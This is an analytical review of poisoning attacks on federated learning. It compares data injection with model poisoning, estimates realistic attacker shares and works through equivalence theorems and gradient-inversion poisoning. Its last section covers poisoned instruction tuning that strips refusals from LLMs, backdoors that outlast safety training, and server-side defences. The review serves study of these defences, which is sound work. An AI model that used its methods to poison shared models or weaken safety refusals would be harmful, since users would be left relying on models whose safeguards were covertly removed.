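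The failure is surprising, because a model trained on the pooled data would probably learn the false label. If the clients shared the 60,000 training pictures equally, the 1,000 mislabelled copies made up a seventh of the attacker's data and only 1.6% of the total, but no honest client held 1,000 correctly labelled copies of the same picture.

Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the failure to the averaging step, which scales down the attacker's update. This also suggests why adding copies doesn't help much. Once the attacker's local model gives the false label with confidence, further copies barely change it, and the server still averages it with nine models that haven't learned that label. In the quadratic example used earlier, if every client reaches its own best model in each round, one client in ten pulls the global model a tenth of the way towards its own, however many copies it holds.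 Controlling a second client would double that distance.

Bhagoji and colleagues multiplied the poisoned update to offset the averaging, which turns the attack into model poisoning. The global model then performed worse overall, because the multiplication enlarged everything the client had learned, including what was unrelated to the chosen picture.

This is good evidence that one injecting client among ten can fail, but it only weakly supports the paper's broader conclusion that data poisoning is much less effective than model poisoning in federated learning, because the test covers one attacker, one dataset and one kind of goal. An ordinary clothing picture also resembles many that honest clients hold, so their training probably opposed the false label even without copies of that exact picture. The result is consistent with Tolpegin and colleagues, who found only moderate damage when 10%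 of clients were malicious and large losses mostly from 30% upwards.

### A quarter of a billion phones

An attacker might not be able to control even a tenth of the clients in a large federation. *Back to the Drawing Board* argues that most research on untargeted poisoning assumes unrealistic numbers. These studies typically simulate federations of 50 to 100 clients that all take part in every round, with 20% to 50% of the clients involved in the attack. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million Android devices to control 25% of them.

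The paper considers up to about 0.1% of clients realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The second figure is lower because the attacker has to break into each device and keep control of it. Phones cost about $25 each to buy, and the attacker must then unlock the operating system. Taking over other people's phones poses the problems already described. In either case, the malicious software has to keep up with frequent changes in the training program. An attacker who could do all this could make money more directly, for example by stealing bank logins. Someone able to reach a tenth of all clients, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably take over the server as well.

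At $25 each, 250 million phones would cost more than $6 billion, but 100,000 phones, or 0.01% of a billion, would cost $2.5 million. That is a lot to spend on making a keyboard slightly worse, but a well-funded attacker could afford it.

The 0.1% for data poisoning is harder to assess, because most of these costs concern breaking into devices, which an attacker who only supplies data doesn't need to do. The paper's ranges are informed estimates rather than measurements, based on published surveys and discussions at a Google workshop, and two of its four authors worked at Google. The ranges also don't show what share of clients someone could reach by spreading a picture or text that many people's phones then store. Tolpegin and colleagues mention that an attacker could also bribe honest participants to poison the model for a few rounds.

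### What a small share does to a large federation

The tests in *Back to the Drawing Board* use far more clients than most, with non-i.i.d. data and plain averaging. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records in 100 classes. The table gives the global model's accuracy from the paper's introduction.

| Data | Clients | Selected per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
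| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The data poisoning did little damage even though each compromised client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled samples. An average honest client had about 20 samples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, and the paper treats 100 times the average as the realistic limit. In one passage it calls the damage within that limit negligible even with 10% of clients compromised, but in another it describes the losses under plain averaging as "non-trivial and dataset dependent".

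The figures for FEMNIST are also inconsistent. The introduction gives accuracy losses of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning, but the detailed results give about 5 and 2, which reverses which attack is worse at these shares. Both sets of figures support the claim that the model still trains to a useful accuracy, which earlier work had denied for plain averaging with even one compromised client.

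Such small shares are also hard to simulate. In a federation of 1,000 clients, 0.1% is one client and 0.01% is a tenth of a client. The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning therefore can't come from compromising that share of the simulated clients.

The paper attributes the robustness to random selection, since many rounds contain no compromised clients. On FEMNIST, with 34 compromised clients, only about 5% of rounds would include any. This can't fully explain robustness in a system that selects 5,000 phones per round, where compromising 0.1% of clients puts five attackers in an average round, though each would have much less weight. In the paper's experiments with 1% of clients compromised, changing the number of clients selected made no noticeable difference to data poisoning. The attackers' small average share of the weight thus seems to contribute more to the robustness than the rounds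 without attackers.

Two choices in the paper make its results look more reassuring than they might be in practice. The paper measures damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. A developer could match this accuracy only by recognising the best round and releasing that version. This measure may miss damage in the final rounds, which mattered so much in the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues. The paper also describes similar losses inconsistently. In explaining why untargeted attacks deserve study, it calls a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production system, because a competitor could profit from it and the developer might never notice. It later calls a loss of about 5 points, well within that range, very low.

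None of the studies in this section attacked a deployed federated system or observed an attack on one. *Back to the Drawing Board* uses public datasets because datasets from real deployments are proprietary.

### Cheap accounts

The estimate of 0.1% depends on the server keeping out fake clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* assumes that production systems have adequate protection against them, and argues that a company whose attackers can operate millions of fake accounts should fix its security checks before it uses federated learning. It cites a 2019 CNN report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. Fake accounts are evidently easy to create, but a company can also find and close them in bulk.

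This is sensible advice for a developer, but it doesn't address what happens when the checks are imperfect. Cao and Gong's argument that one computer can emulate many phones applies to any federation that doesn't verify devices. If an app has 100,000 genuine clients, an attacker needs only about 100 fake ones to make up 0.1% of the total, and about 11,000 to make up 10%. Fake accounts on a social network don't automatically become clients in training, because the server may require a particular device or app version.

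(*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* uses "Sybil attack" for any collaborative attack, whether by several real attackers or by invented clients.)

### Federations with few members

The same percentage can mean a million phones or less than one hospital.

| Federation | Share of one client | Clients needed for 0.1% | Clients needed for 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 hospitals | 20% | 1 | 1 |
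| 50 banks | 2% | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 sensors | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion phones | 0.0000001% | 1 million | 100 million |

An attacker who corrupts the records of one hospital in five has poisoned 20% of the clients, the share at which Tolpegin and colleagues measured losses of 2 to 29 points on the attacked class. The hospital would take part in every round, so the model would have no attack-free rounds in which to recover. Its data might also differ from the other hospitals' data, which could make the damage larger or smaller than in a test where images are randomly divided among clients.

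*Back to the Drawing Board* concludes that data poisoning has no impact on federations of organisations, but its test used a federation with 50 members. Each organisation in the test collects data from many users, some of whom supply poisoned data. The compromised users are spread over all the organisations in one version and concentrated in a few in the other. The attacks had negligible effects in both. The paper explains that honest users outnumber compromised ones within each organisation, or that honest organisations outnumber compromised ones. The second reason is much weaker for a federation of five hospitals than for one of 50 banks.

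Outnumbering the attackers may not be enough in the first case either, because the test lets each compromised user supply 100 times the average amount of data. At that rate, 0.1% of users supply about 9% of the data, and 1% supply half. An organisation could easily notice contributions of that size. The paper points out that organisations, unlike a server that trains on phones, can inspect what their users send and remove mislabelled samples. It leaves clean-label attacks, which would pass such an inspection, to future work.

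The paper dismisses model poisoning as impractical when the clients are organisations, and doesn't test it. Banks and hospitals have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would have to stay inside their systems throughout training, whereas a thief copying a database needs only brief access. This is a reasonable argument against the threat of an attacker controlling the training software, but it applies less to data injection, because false records stay in a hospital's database after the attacker has left.

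### Rare inputs

Honest clients dilute an attack most where they have data of their own. *Back to the Drawing Board* studies only untargeted attacks, which have to overcome honest data on every class, and acknowledges that other aims may be easier. It cites Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020, not the FedNova team), who used data and model poisoning to plant a backdoor that made a shared model misclassify inputs from outside its usual distribution. According to *Back to the Drawing Board*, simple data poisoning with false labels can plant such a backdoor even in a system with advanced defences, although similar label flipping does not affect general accuracy in an undefended one.

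An attack can need fewer clients when it targets something rare in the data. Suppose a federation has 10,000 clients with 50 pictures each, and only 20 of the 500,000 pictures show a certain unusual truck. If ten attackers, or 0.1% of clients, each add ten pictures of such trucks labelled "car", they add only 0.02% to the data, but the false labels for this truck outnumber the correct ones by five to one. Whether the model learns the error depends on how much the unusual truck looks like an ordinary one, since the model also trains on many ordinary trucks correctly labelled "truck".

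The shift may also last longer if honest clients' training doesn't oppose it, as with a backdoor whose trigger they never see. In the example of one client among ten, honest training held the global model to a tenth of the distance. Without that opposition, the attacker covers a tenth of the remaining distance in each round, and after seven rounds the model would be more than halfway there. Progress in a real network would be less regular. A single client may be enough in such cases if it takes part often, but the attacker must guess which inputs are rare without seeing anyone else's data.

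## Data injection compared with model poisoning

Bhagoji and colleagues took the failure of their 1,000 mislabelled copies as evidence that data poisoning is much weaker than model poisoning. Model poisoning must be at least as strong, because an attacker who can send any update can also send the one that injected samples would have produced. It is harder to say how much stronger it is. For some simple models the advantage disappears in the long run, but in experiments on neural networks it is large.

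### Why model poisoning is at least as strong

Suppose client $k$ starts a round from the global model $w_t$, and an attacker may add any collection of samples $A$ to its data. The attacker can then produce these updates:

$$U_k = \{\mathrm{Train}(w_t,\, D_k \uplus A) - w_t \;:\; A \text{ any collection of samples}\}$$

A model poisoner on the same client can send any list of numbers of the right length, including everything in $U_k$, so for any goal its best choice is at least as good as the best choice in $U_k$. The same holds over many rounds and many clients, because the model poisoner can calculate in each round what injection would have produced and send that. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) gives the usual short explanation that model poisoning is stronger because the updates need not correspond to ordinary local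 training.

The argument assumes that both attackers control the same clients and know the same things. Under FedAvg, they must also be able to report the same number of samples, because injected samples raise the client's weight and lower everyone else's. A model poisoner limited to reporting the original number could send a larger update to make up for the client's lower weight, but would need to know the honest clients' updates to offset their larger weights.

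Model poisoning allows a larger choice of updates than data injection, but this doesn't always allow more damage. The last layer of a typical classifier adds a constant, called a bias, to the score of each class. With the usual loss, the gradients for these constants sum to zero whatever the sample and its label, so plain gradient steps can never raise all of them together. A model poisoner can raise them all by the same amount, but this doesn't change the predictions, which depend only on the differences between the scores.

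The argument also concerns the best possible attack of each kind, but experiments compare particular attacks. A badly designed model poisoning attack can do less damage than well-chosen injected samples.

### What injection has in its favour

A stronger attack isn't necessarily a more likely one, since injection needs less access.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) adds that data poisoning is harder to detect than model poisoning. A client that trained correctly on poisoned data can hand over its entire dataset and prove that it did the prescribed calculations. It can also claim that the data is sincere. In content moderation, for example, people disagree about which words are abusive, so a server that discards unusual contributions may be discarding a minority's views. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI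 Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about text: even genuine contributors would disagree about how to complete "vaccines are".

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) discusses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. With such a proof, a client could show that its updates are consistent with a dataset it committed to at the start, without revealing the data. This would prevent model poisoning, the stronger attack, by ruling out invented updates, but a client could still commit to a poisoned dataset.

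### Multiplying an update

The clearest case of an update that ordinary training would not normally produce is model replacement, an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The attacker first trains a local model $X$ with the desired behaviour, often a backdoor, and then multiplies the update to cancel the effect of averaging. If the client has weight $p_k$ and the honest clients' updates roughly cancel out, the attacker sends

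$$\Delta_k = \frac{X - w_t}{p_k}$$

and the new global model is approximately $X$. A client with a tenth of the weight has to multiply its update by ten. For example, if a parameter is 1 in the global model and 2 in $X$, the client sends an increase of 10, and averaging reduces it to the desired 1.

Under data injection, a client that has trained its local model to 2 sends an increase of 1, and the global parameter rises only to 1.1. To match the scaled update, the injected samples would have to bring the local model to 11. The copies in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment apparently did not make the local model overshoot like this, but with some models an attacker can choose data that causes an overshoot of any size.

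### When data can do as much as false gradients

Farhadkhani and colleagues studied personalised federated learning, in which each client $n$ keeps a local model $\theta_n$ of its own and all clients share a global model $\rho$. Training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \sum_n \mathcal{R}(\rho, \theta_n)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_n$ measures how badly the local model fits the client's data. The regulariser $\mathcal{R}$ penalises the distance between the local and global models, and its simplest version is the squared distance weighted by $\lambda$, $\lambda\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the models closer together, and in the limit they become one shared model, as in ordinary federated learning.

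In each round, a client fits its local model and reports the gradient of its penalty with respect to $\rho$, which in effect tells the server how strongly and in which direction the client pulls the global model. The server sums these gradients and uses the result to update $\rho$. In a gradient attack, a client reports arbitrary gradients, so the attack is a form of model poisoning.

The result depends on a condition called local PAC* learning, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and the asterisk means that the definition ignores computing time. Under this condition, an honest client that provides enough data will, with high probability, get a local model as close as it likes to the one it prefers, whatever data the other clients hold. This is desirable because it rewards clients for contributing, but it also means that an attacker can get any local model it wants by providing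 enough data that fits that model.

The theorem also requires a convex loss for every client and a constant learning rate. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck in a valley that isn't the lowest. Under these conditions, and for three common penalties including the squared distance, the following two statements are equivalent for any target model $\theta^\dagger$:

- A client can send gradients that settle down to a fixed value and make the global model converge to $\theta^\dagger$.
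- For any distance $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there is a dataset with which the client can bring the trained global model within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta^\dagger$.

### A worked case with ten clients

Suppose ten clients fit lines of the form $y = \theta x$. Nine are honest and have so much data that their local slopes stay at 1. The penalty is the squared distance between each local slope and the global slope, so the best global slope is the mean of the ten local ones. The tenth client wants the global slope to be 2.

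The proof first turns a gradient attack into a fixed local model. At a global slope of 2, each of the nine honest clients reports a gradient of $2\lambda(2-1) = 2\lambda$, for a total of $18\lambda$. To keep the global slope at 2, the attacker must report $-18\lambda$. A client with local slope $\theta$ would report $2\lambda(2-\theta)$, which equals $-18\lambda$ when $\theta = 11$. The attacker can therefore replace the false gradient with the honest gradient of a client whose slope is 11. The mean of the local slopes is then $(9 \times 1 + 11)/10 = 2$, which matches the global slope. Because the loss is convex, a point where all the gradients sum to zero is a minimum of the total loss.

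The proof then turns the fixed model into data. The attacker supplies many points on the line $y = 11x$, and local PAC* learning brings the slope of the attacker's model close to 11.

The number of points the attacker needs depends on $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 5$ and all of the attacker's points are at $x = 1$, with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$ per point, then 10 points bring the global slope to 1.53, 100 to 1.92 and 1,000 to 1.99. If $\lambda$ were a hundred times larger, the attacker would need a hundred times as many points for the same result, provided the honest slopes stayed at 1.

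An attacker who knows $\lambda$ can use far fewer points by exaggerating the slope further. Ten points on $y = 20x$ bring the global slope to exactly 2, as does a single point at $x = 1$, $y = 101$. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that one point is always enough in linear regression with the squared penalty. That point becomes very conspicuous in a large federation, because its input must grow in proportion to the number of clients $N$ and its label in proportion to $N^2$. The attacker can use inputs of ordinary size instead, but then the number of points needed grows with $N^2$.

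An attacker who controls several clients can exaggerate less in each one. Two malicious clients among the ten would each need a slope of 6, while five would each need a slope of only 3, which might pass for unusual but genuine data.

### Two thousand points against sixty thousand

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits from MNIST, with one attacker and ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each. The target model mislabels every digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0.

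The first attack was a gradient attack. The attacker subtracts its own contribution from the global model's change in the previous round to obtain the sum of the other clients' gradients. It assumes that this sum will be about the same in the next round and reports the gradient that should bring the global model closest to the target. It needs only the learning rate and the successive global models, which every client receives. The attack succeeded with the squared penalty.

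The team then converted it into data for a linear classifier. Random images labelled by the desired local model might be needed in very large numbers, so the attacker generated images close to the boundaries where that model assigns the labels equal probability, since these give the most information about where the boundaries lie. The attacker achieved the complete relabelling with 2,000 such images, equal to 3.3% of the honest clients' data.

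These 2,000 points were not valid images, because their pixel values could fall outside the permitted range. A version restricted to valid values was equally effective but needed significantly more points. A server or app that checks the format of its inputs would therefore force the attacker to use more points but would not prevent the attack.

A single client changed the labels of all ten digits, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker, with a similar share of the clients, couldn't change the label of one picture. The first attacker designed its data points to push the local model far beyond the target, and neither the linear model nor the squared penalty limited how far it could go.

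Farhadkhani and colleagues present their result as an answer to *Back to the Drawing Board*, which considered gradient attacks largely unrealistic. They show that an attacker may not need control of the software to do the same harm. But their attacker was one client in eleven, or 9%, so the experiment doesn't address the objection that an attacker could hardly control that share of a billion phones.

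### Limiting each client's pull

With the squared penalty, a client's pull on the global model grows with its distance, so a sufficiently extreme local model can outweigh any number of moderate ones. Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend replacing the penalty with

$$\mathcal{R}(\rho,\theta_n) = \lambda\sqrt{1 + \lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert^2}$$

This penalty is roughly quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones. Its gradient for a single client never exceeds $\lambda$ in magnitude, so the server can reject any larger reported gradient.

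In the example with ten clients, let $F$ attackers hold infinitely steep slopes, so that each pulls with the full strength $\lambda$, while the other $H$ clients stay at 1. If the global slope moves a distance $d$ away from 1, each honest client pulls it back with strength $\lambda d/\sqrt{1+d^2}$. The forces balance when

$$H\,\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+d^2}} = F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{F}{\sqrt{H^2-F^2}}$$

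| Attackers among ten clients | Largest possible shift of the global slope |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 5 | No limit |

A single attacker can no longer get close to a slope of 2. But the limit rises faster than the number of attackers and disappears when they make up half of the clients. In the experiment with digits, the gradient attack also failed against a closely related penalty, the plain distance $\lambda\lVert\rho-\theta_n\rVert$.

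The equivalence theorem still holds with these penalties. They equally reduce what an attacker can achieve with false gradients and with false data.

Because of the theorem, limits on defences against gradient attacks also apply to data poisoning. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that no algorithm can give their robustness guarantee if half or more of the clients supply poisoned data. If fewer do, say $F$ of $N$ clients, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the honest clients' average will be less than $F/(N-F)$ times the greatest distance between two honest clients' preferred models. This multiple is one ninth with one attacker among ten clients, and two thirds with four. The limit also rises as honest clients disagree more, so an attacker may be able to move the global model further.

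### Where the equivalence stops

The theorem compares the models that training eventually reaches. It covers gradient attacks that converge, but not model replacement just before a model's release, where an attacker behaves honestly for most of the training and then sends one enormous update in the last round.

The theorem also sets no limit on the number or kind of samples. In a federation of 1,000 clients with slopes near 1, a single attacker would need a local slope of 1,001 to bring the mean to 2. If the application accepts no label above 5, only points with tiny inputs lie on such a line, and each has so little influence on the fit that the attacker would need an enormous number of them. The dataset that the theorem guarantees would therefore be too large to upload unnoticed.

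Deep neural networks generally don't meet the conditions. Their losses aren't convex, and they have no unique preferred model, because swapping two neurons together with their connections changes the parameters without changing what the network computes. Farhadkhani and colleagues can apply the theory only to the last layer, with the earlier layers trained beforehand and fixed. They report a successful attack of this kind on a network for CIFAR-10. To carry it out with data, an attacker would have to find images, perhaps with a generative model, that the fixed layers turn into the desired internal values.

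### Turning gradients into pictures

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tried to extend the idea to whole neural networks. The paper argues that earlier comparisons were unfair because gradient attackers could revise their attack at every step, while data poisoners usually had to choose their samples once. In its experiments, both could revise their attack at every step. The attacker knew the model's current parameters and the rule for combining gradients, and had some data similar to the training data, but couldn't see the genuine samples used in each step.

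The method borrows from privacy research, where an attacker tries to reconstruct someone's private picture from the gradient it produced. Here the attacker starts from a harmful gradient and adjusts the pixels of some pictures until their gradient resembles it. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than a typical network has parameters. The earlier *Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al., 2020) also matched gradient directions, but it made small changes to training pictures so that the model would misclassify a particular image.

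Bouaziz and colleagues tested three harmful gradients on a small convolutional network. One reverses the direction of training, another is meant to stall it, and the third, "Little is Enough", shifts the average honest gradient by a calculated multiple of its normal variation. With plain stochastic gradient descent and averaging, all three reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, when 1% of the gradients were false. When the attacks used poisoned pictures instead of false gradients, again at 1%, the first two slowed training only slightly. "Little is Enough" still made training collapse in three of four runs, even though every poisoned picture had valid pixel values.

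Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning attack to make a neural network completely useless. The result shows that severe damage doesn't require convexity, but four runs are too few to estimate how often the attack would succeed.

The gap is clearest with Adam, a popular training method that normalises gradient size. The table gives the network's best validation accuracy in percent. Without an attack, the network reached 67.1%.

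| Poisoned share | Reversal, as gradients | Reversal, as pictures | Little is Enough, as gradients | Little is Enough, as pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10.0 | 66.4 | 10.2 | 66.3 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 66.5 | 10.3 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 63.6 | 10.1 | 65.7 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 61.2 | 10.2 | 62.1 |

False gradients ruined the model at a share of 1%, while injected pictures at a share of 20% lowered its score by about five or six percentage points. With 20% injected pictures, the reversal attack also delayed the best result from the 4th pass over the data to the 34th, which would be expensive for a large model.

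The attack did more damage when the attacker could use any pixel values than when the poisoned pictures had to stay close to genuine ones. It was also much less successful against a small vision transformer, a different type of network, and needed a larger share of poisoned data there.

These experiments gave the attacker advantages it may lack in federated learning. Poisoned pictures were added to the genuine ones in a fixed proportion at every training step. In a federation, the attacker's client may miss most rounds, and it takes many training steps between averages. The attacker could replace the injected samples between rounds, but replacing them between steps would require interfering with the training program, which is no longer data injection. A proof that ties the client to a dataset fixed at the start would also prevent replacement between rounds.

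*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) gives the attacker much less freedom. The attacker can't alter any inputs and may flip only a limited share of the labels in each round, choosing those that turn the gradient furthest from the honest direction. The paper focuses on softmax regression, which has a convex loss, so it doesn't show that label flipping can match gradient attacks on deep networks.

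### What changes with robust aggregation

The equivalence theorem assumes the server simply adds up the gradients it receives. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether the two kinds of attack still do similar harm when the server uses robust aggregation. They let $f$ of $n$ clients be malicious and measured the error as how far the honest clients' average loss exceeds its minimum.

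Data poisoning alone can force an error that grows like

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\zeta$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ and $\mu$ how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. No algorithm in the broad class they studied can avoid this.

Suppose a server must estimate the mean of the honest clients' data and has been told that two of its ten clients are malicious. Eight clients report 0 and two report 10. If the two reporting 10 are malicious, the correct mean is 0. If they are honest clients with unusual data, and two of the clients reporting 0 are malicious, the honest reports are six zeros and two tens, with a mean of 2.5. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 1.25 in one of them. Malicious clients can cause this error using only data that an honest client might have, without sending false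 gradients.

Farhadkhani and colleagues then show that one robust method keeps the error within the same order of growth even if the malicious clients can send anything. Their proof covers a class of well-behaved losses and assumes that the malicious share stays clearly below half. In this sense, arbitrary updates are no harder to defend against than bad data. But the result concerns growth rates and doesn't show that the two attacks do equal damage. Working out the constants in the two proofs for 10% malicious clients gives bounds that differ by a factor of more than 100.

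The same work compares poisoning all the data on a few clients with poisoning some of the data on every client, as a widespread injection would. In the second case, if $b$ of the $m$ samples on each client are poisoned, they add an error that grows like $(b/m)(\sigma^2/\mu)$, where $\sigma$ measures the variation among samples within a client. When data varies more between clients than within each client, an attacker who poisons 10% of all samples does more harm by filling ten of 100 clients with poisoned data than by poisoning a tenth of the data on all 100. This comparison assumes the best available defence, which for scattered samples includes a step on each client as well as the one at the server.

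Boudou and colleagues did prove a gap, but in a different quantity. The error in the 2024 result measures how well training finds the minimum, while they studied generalisation, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. They analysed it through stability, which is how much the trained model can change when a single honest sample changes. A model that depends heavily on individual samples may do well on those samples and badly on new ones.

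When $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and the server averages the $n-f$ gradients that agree best with one another, data poisoning worsens stability for convex losses by a term that grows like $f/(n-f)$. If the malicious clients can send anything and make up at least a third of all clients, the term grows at least like $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$, which is larger.

Part of the reason is that data limits how large a gradient can be. Suppose there are 15 clients, five of them malicious. Five honest clients send a gradient of 1 and five send −1, and no possible sample produces a gradient larger than 1. The server averages the ten gradients with the smallest variance. If the attackers all send 2, the server keeps their gradients and the five honest ones at 1, and discards those at −1. The average is then 1.5, although the honest average is 0. Data poisoners can send at most 1, so they can also get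 the −1 group discarded but can't push the average above 1. With seven attackers and eight honest clients split evenly between 1 and −1, false gradients can raise the average to about 2.3, while poisoned data can't raise it above 1.

Model poisoners can also react to what they observe. In the proof, they watch the honest gradients and change their behaviour completely if a single honest sample is different. Data poisoners can't do this because they have to choose their data before training. An attacker has little obvious reason to make a model depend on one sample in this way, so the proof is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is in practice.

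Boudou and colleagues measured the gap on an artificial problem with 15 clients, of which one to seven were malicious. False gradients caused a significantly larger generalisation error than the worst possible poisoned data for every number of attackers. However, the team has not proved that the gap grows in the same way when fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, which is the range that matters most for large federations. The gap there may be only a constant factor.

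## Injected text in the federated fine-tuning of language models

Most of the experiments so far used models that classify pictures or records. To make a chatbot, a developer takes a language model that can already predict text and trains it further on instructions paired with good responses. This stage is called instruction tuning. Some pairs show the model refusing a harmful request. In federated instruction tuning, the pairs stay with the clients, so the server can't check whether a client's pairs teach the model to refuse such requests or comply with them.

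### Training a small part of a large model

A model with billions of parameters is too large for most clients to retrain and send back every round. They usually train an adapter instead, a small set of added parameters, and leave the original ones frozen. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes LoRA (low-rank adaptation) as the mainstream method. To a frozen matrix of parameters $W_0$, it adds the product of two thin matrices:

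$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, where $r$ is a small number called the rank. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 16.8 million adapter parameters at rank 32 for Llama2-7B-Chat, which has over 6.7 billion parameters. Training proceeds in the usual rounds, but the clients and the server exchange only the adapter.

A model's refusals can depend on a small part of the fine-tuning data. In a federation described in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), safety examples made up 3% of each client's data. The tuned model scored 95 for safety with these examples and 38.5 without them, while its score for general helpfulness was almost the same. An attacker might therefore weaken a model's refusals in a way that ordinary tests of its abilities would not reveal.

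### Three malicious clients among ten

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested this with Llama2-7B and ten clients, each holding 500 pairs. In each of 100 rounds, the server selected three clients at random, and each of those took ten training steps. Seven honest clients held real conversations between people and chatbots from the LMSYS-Chat or WildChat collection. The other three held only harmful requests with compliant answers, taken from a public safety dataset or another language model. These three trained as prescribed, so the attack was data poisoning, although they replaced their genuine data instead of adding to it.

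The table shows the percentage of the model's responses to harmful requests that MD-Judge, a language model used as a safety classifier, rated as safe. It also shows the model's helpfulness on a ten-point scale. The "repaired" columns show results after further training at the server.

| Honest data | Malicious data | Safe, no attack | Safe, attacked | Safe, repaired | Helpful, no attack | Helpful, attacked | Helpful, repaired |
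| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS-Chat | Public | 66.2% | 26.0% | 84.2% | 4.19 | 4.14 | 4.23 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66.2% | 11.4% | 83.1% | 4.19 | 4.19 | 4.18 |
| WildChat | Public | 43.3% | 12.3% | 82.1% | 4.75 | 4.54 | 4.33 |
| WildChat | Generated | 43.3% | 5.8% | 72.5% | 4.75 | 4.40 | 4.13 |

The attack lowered the share of safe responses by 31 to 55 percentage points but lowered helpfulness by at most 0.35 points. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 70%, which matches none of these drops in percentage points. With 50 or 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, the share of safe responses fell from about 55% to about 10%.

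Ye and colleagues started from the pre-trained version of Llama2, so the model had to learn its refusals from the honest clients' conversations. The malicious clients mostly kept it from learning them, which may be easier than removing refusals that a developer has already trained into a model.

Pure injection would probably have done somewhat less damage. If the three clients had each added 500 harmful pairs to 500 genuine ones, the harmful pairs would have made up 23% of the data (1,500 of 6,500) instead of 30%.

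Six existing robust aggregation rules hardly helped. None raised the share of safe responses by more than 5.4 points in the four tests in the table. Ye and colleagues explain that training a model to answer harmful requests in detail is similar to training it to answer ordinary ones, so the resulting updates look alike. When they compared the updates of clients with five different kinds of data, the malicious updates did not form a separate group.

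### Repair at the server

Ye and colleagues propose repairing the model after the last round. The server trains the averaged adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of its own, some of which pair an ordinary request with a helpful answer and the rest a harmful request with a safe one. The server doesn't need to know which clients were malicious.

Safety depended heavily on the source of these pairs. The results in the table are for pairs generated by a separate language model. With pairs from an existing dataset, only 13% to 44% of responses were safe. When the attacked model generated its own pairs, 58% to 73% were safe, but helpfulness fell from 4.14 to 3.73 in one test.

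The repaired models were safer than models that nobody had attacked, because the server's repair supplied safety training that the honest clients' data lacked. The repair also raised an unattacked model's rate of safe responses on WildChat from 43.3% to 74.6%. Such training would be useful in any federation that tunes a chatbot.

A backdoor could be harder to repair, since the server wouldn't know the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides some encouraging evidence from centralised training. The researchers taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger, then trained it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the backdoor's success rate below 30%. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and they cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in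 larger models.

### Later attacks on refusals

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a newer model, Llama3.1-8B, with two to five malicious clients out of ten. In one combination of datasets, the share of safe responses fell from 75.8% to 20.8% with two malicious clients, 14.8% with three and 7.3% with four. Two clients were therefore enough to cause most of the drop. The experiment didn't test one malicious client alone, so it can't show whether one would have been enough.

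The same team argues that malicious updates can be distinguished from honest ones. They trained a simple classifier on adapter updates labelled as honest or malicious, and used it to reduce the weight of suspicious clients. With three malicious clients, the best version kept 77.1% of responses safe, compared with 20.6% for the best of seven existing methods. However, the classifier was trained and tested on updates from the same kinds of malicious data. It also requires clients to start their adapters from known random values, and may work poorly on a different language model.

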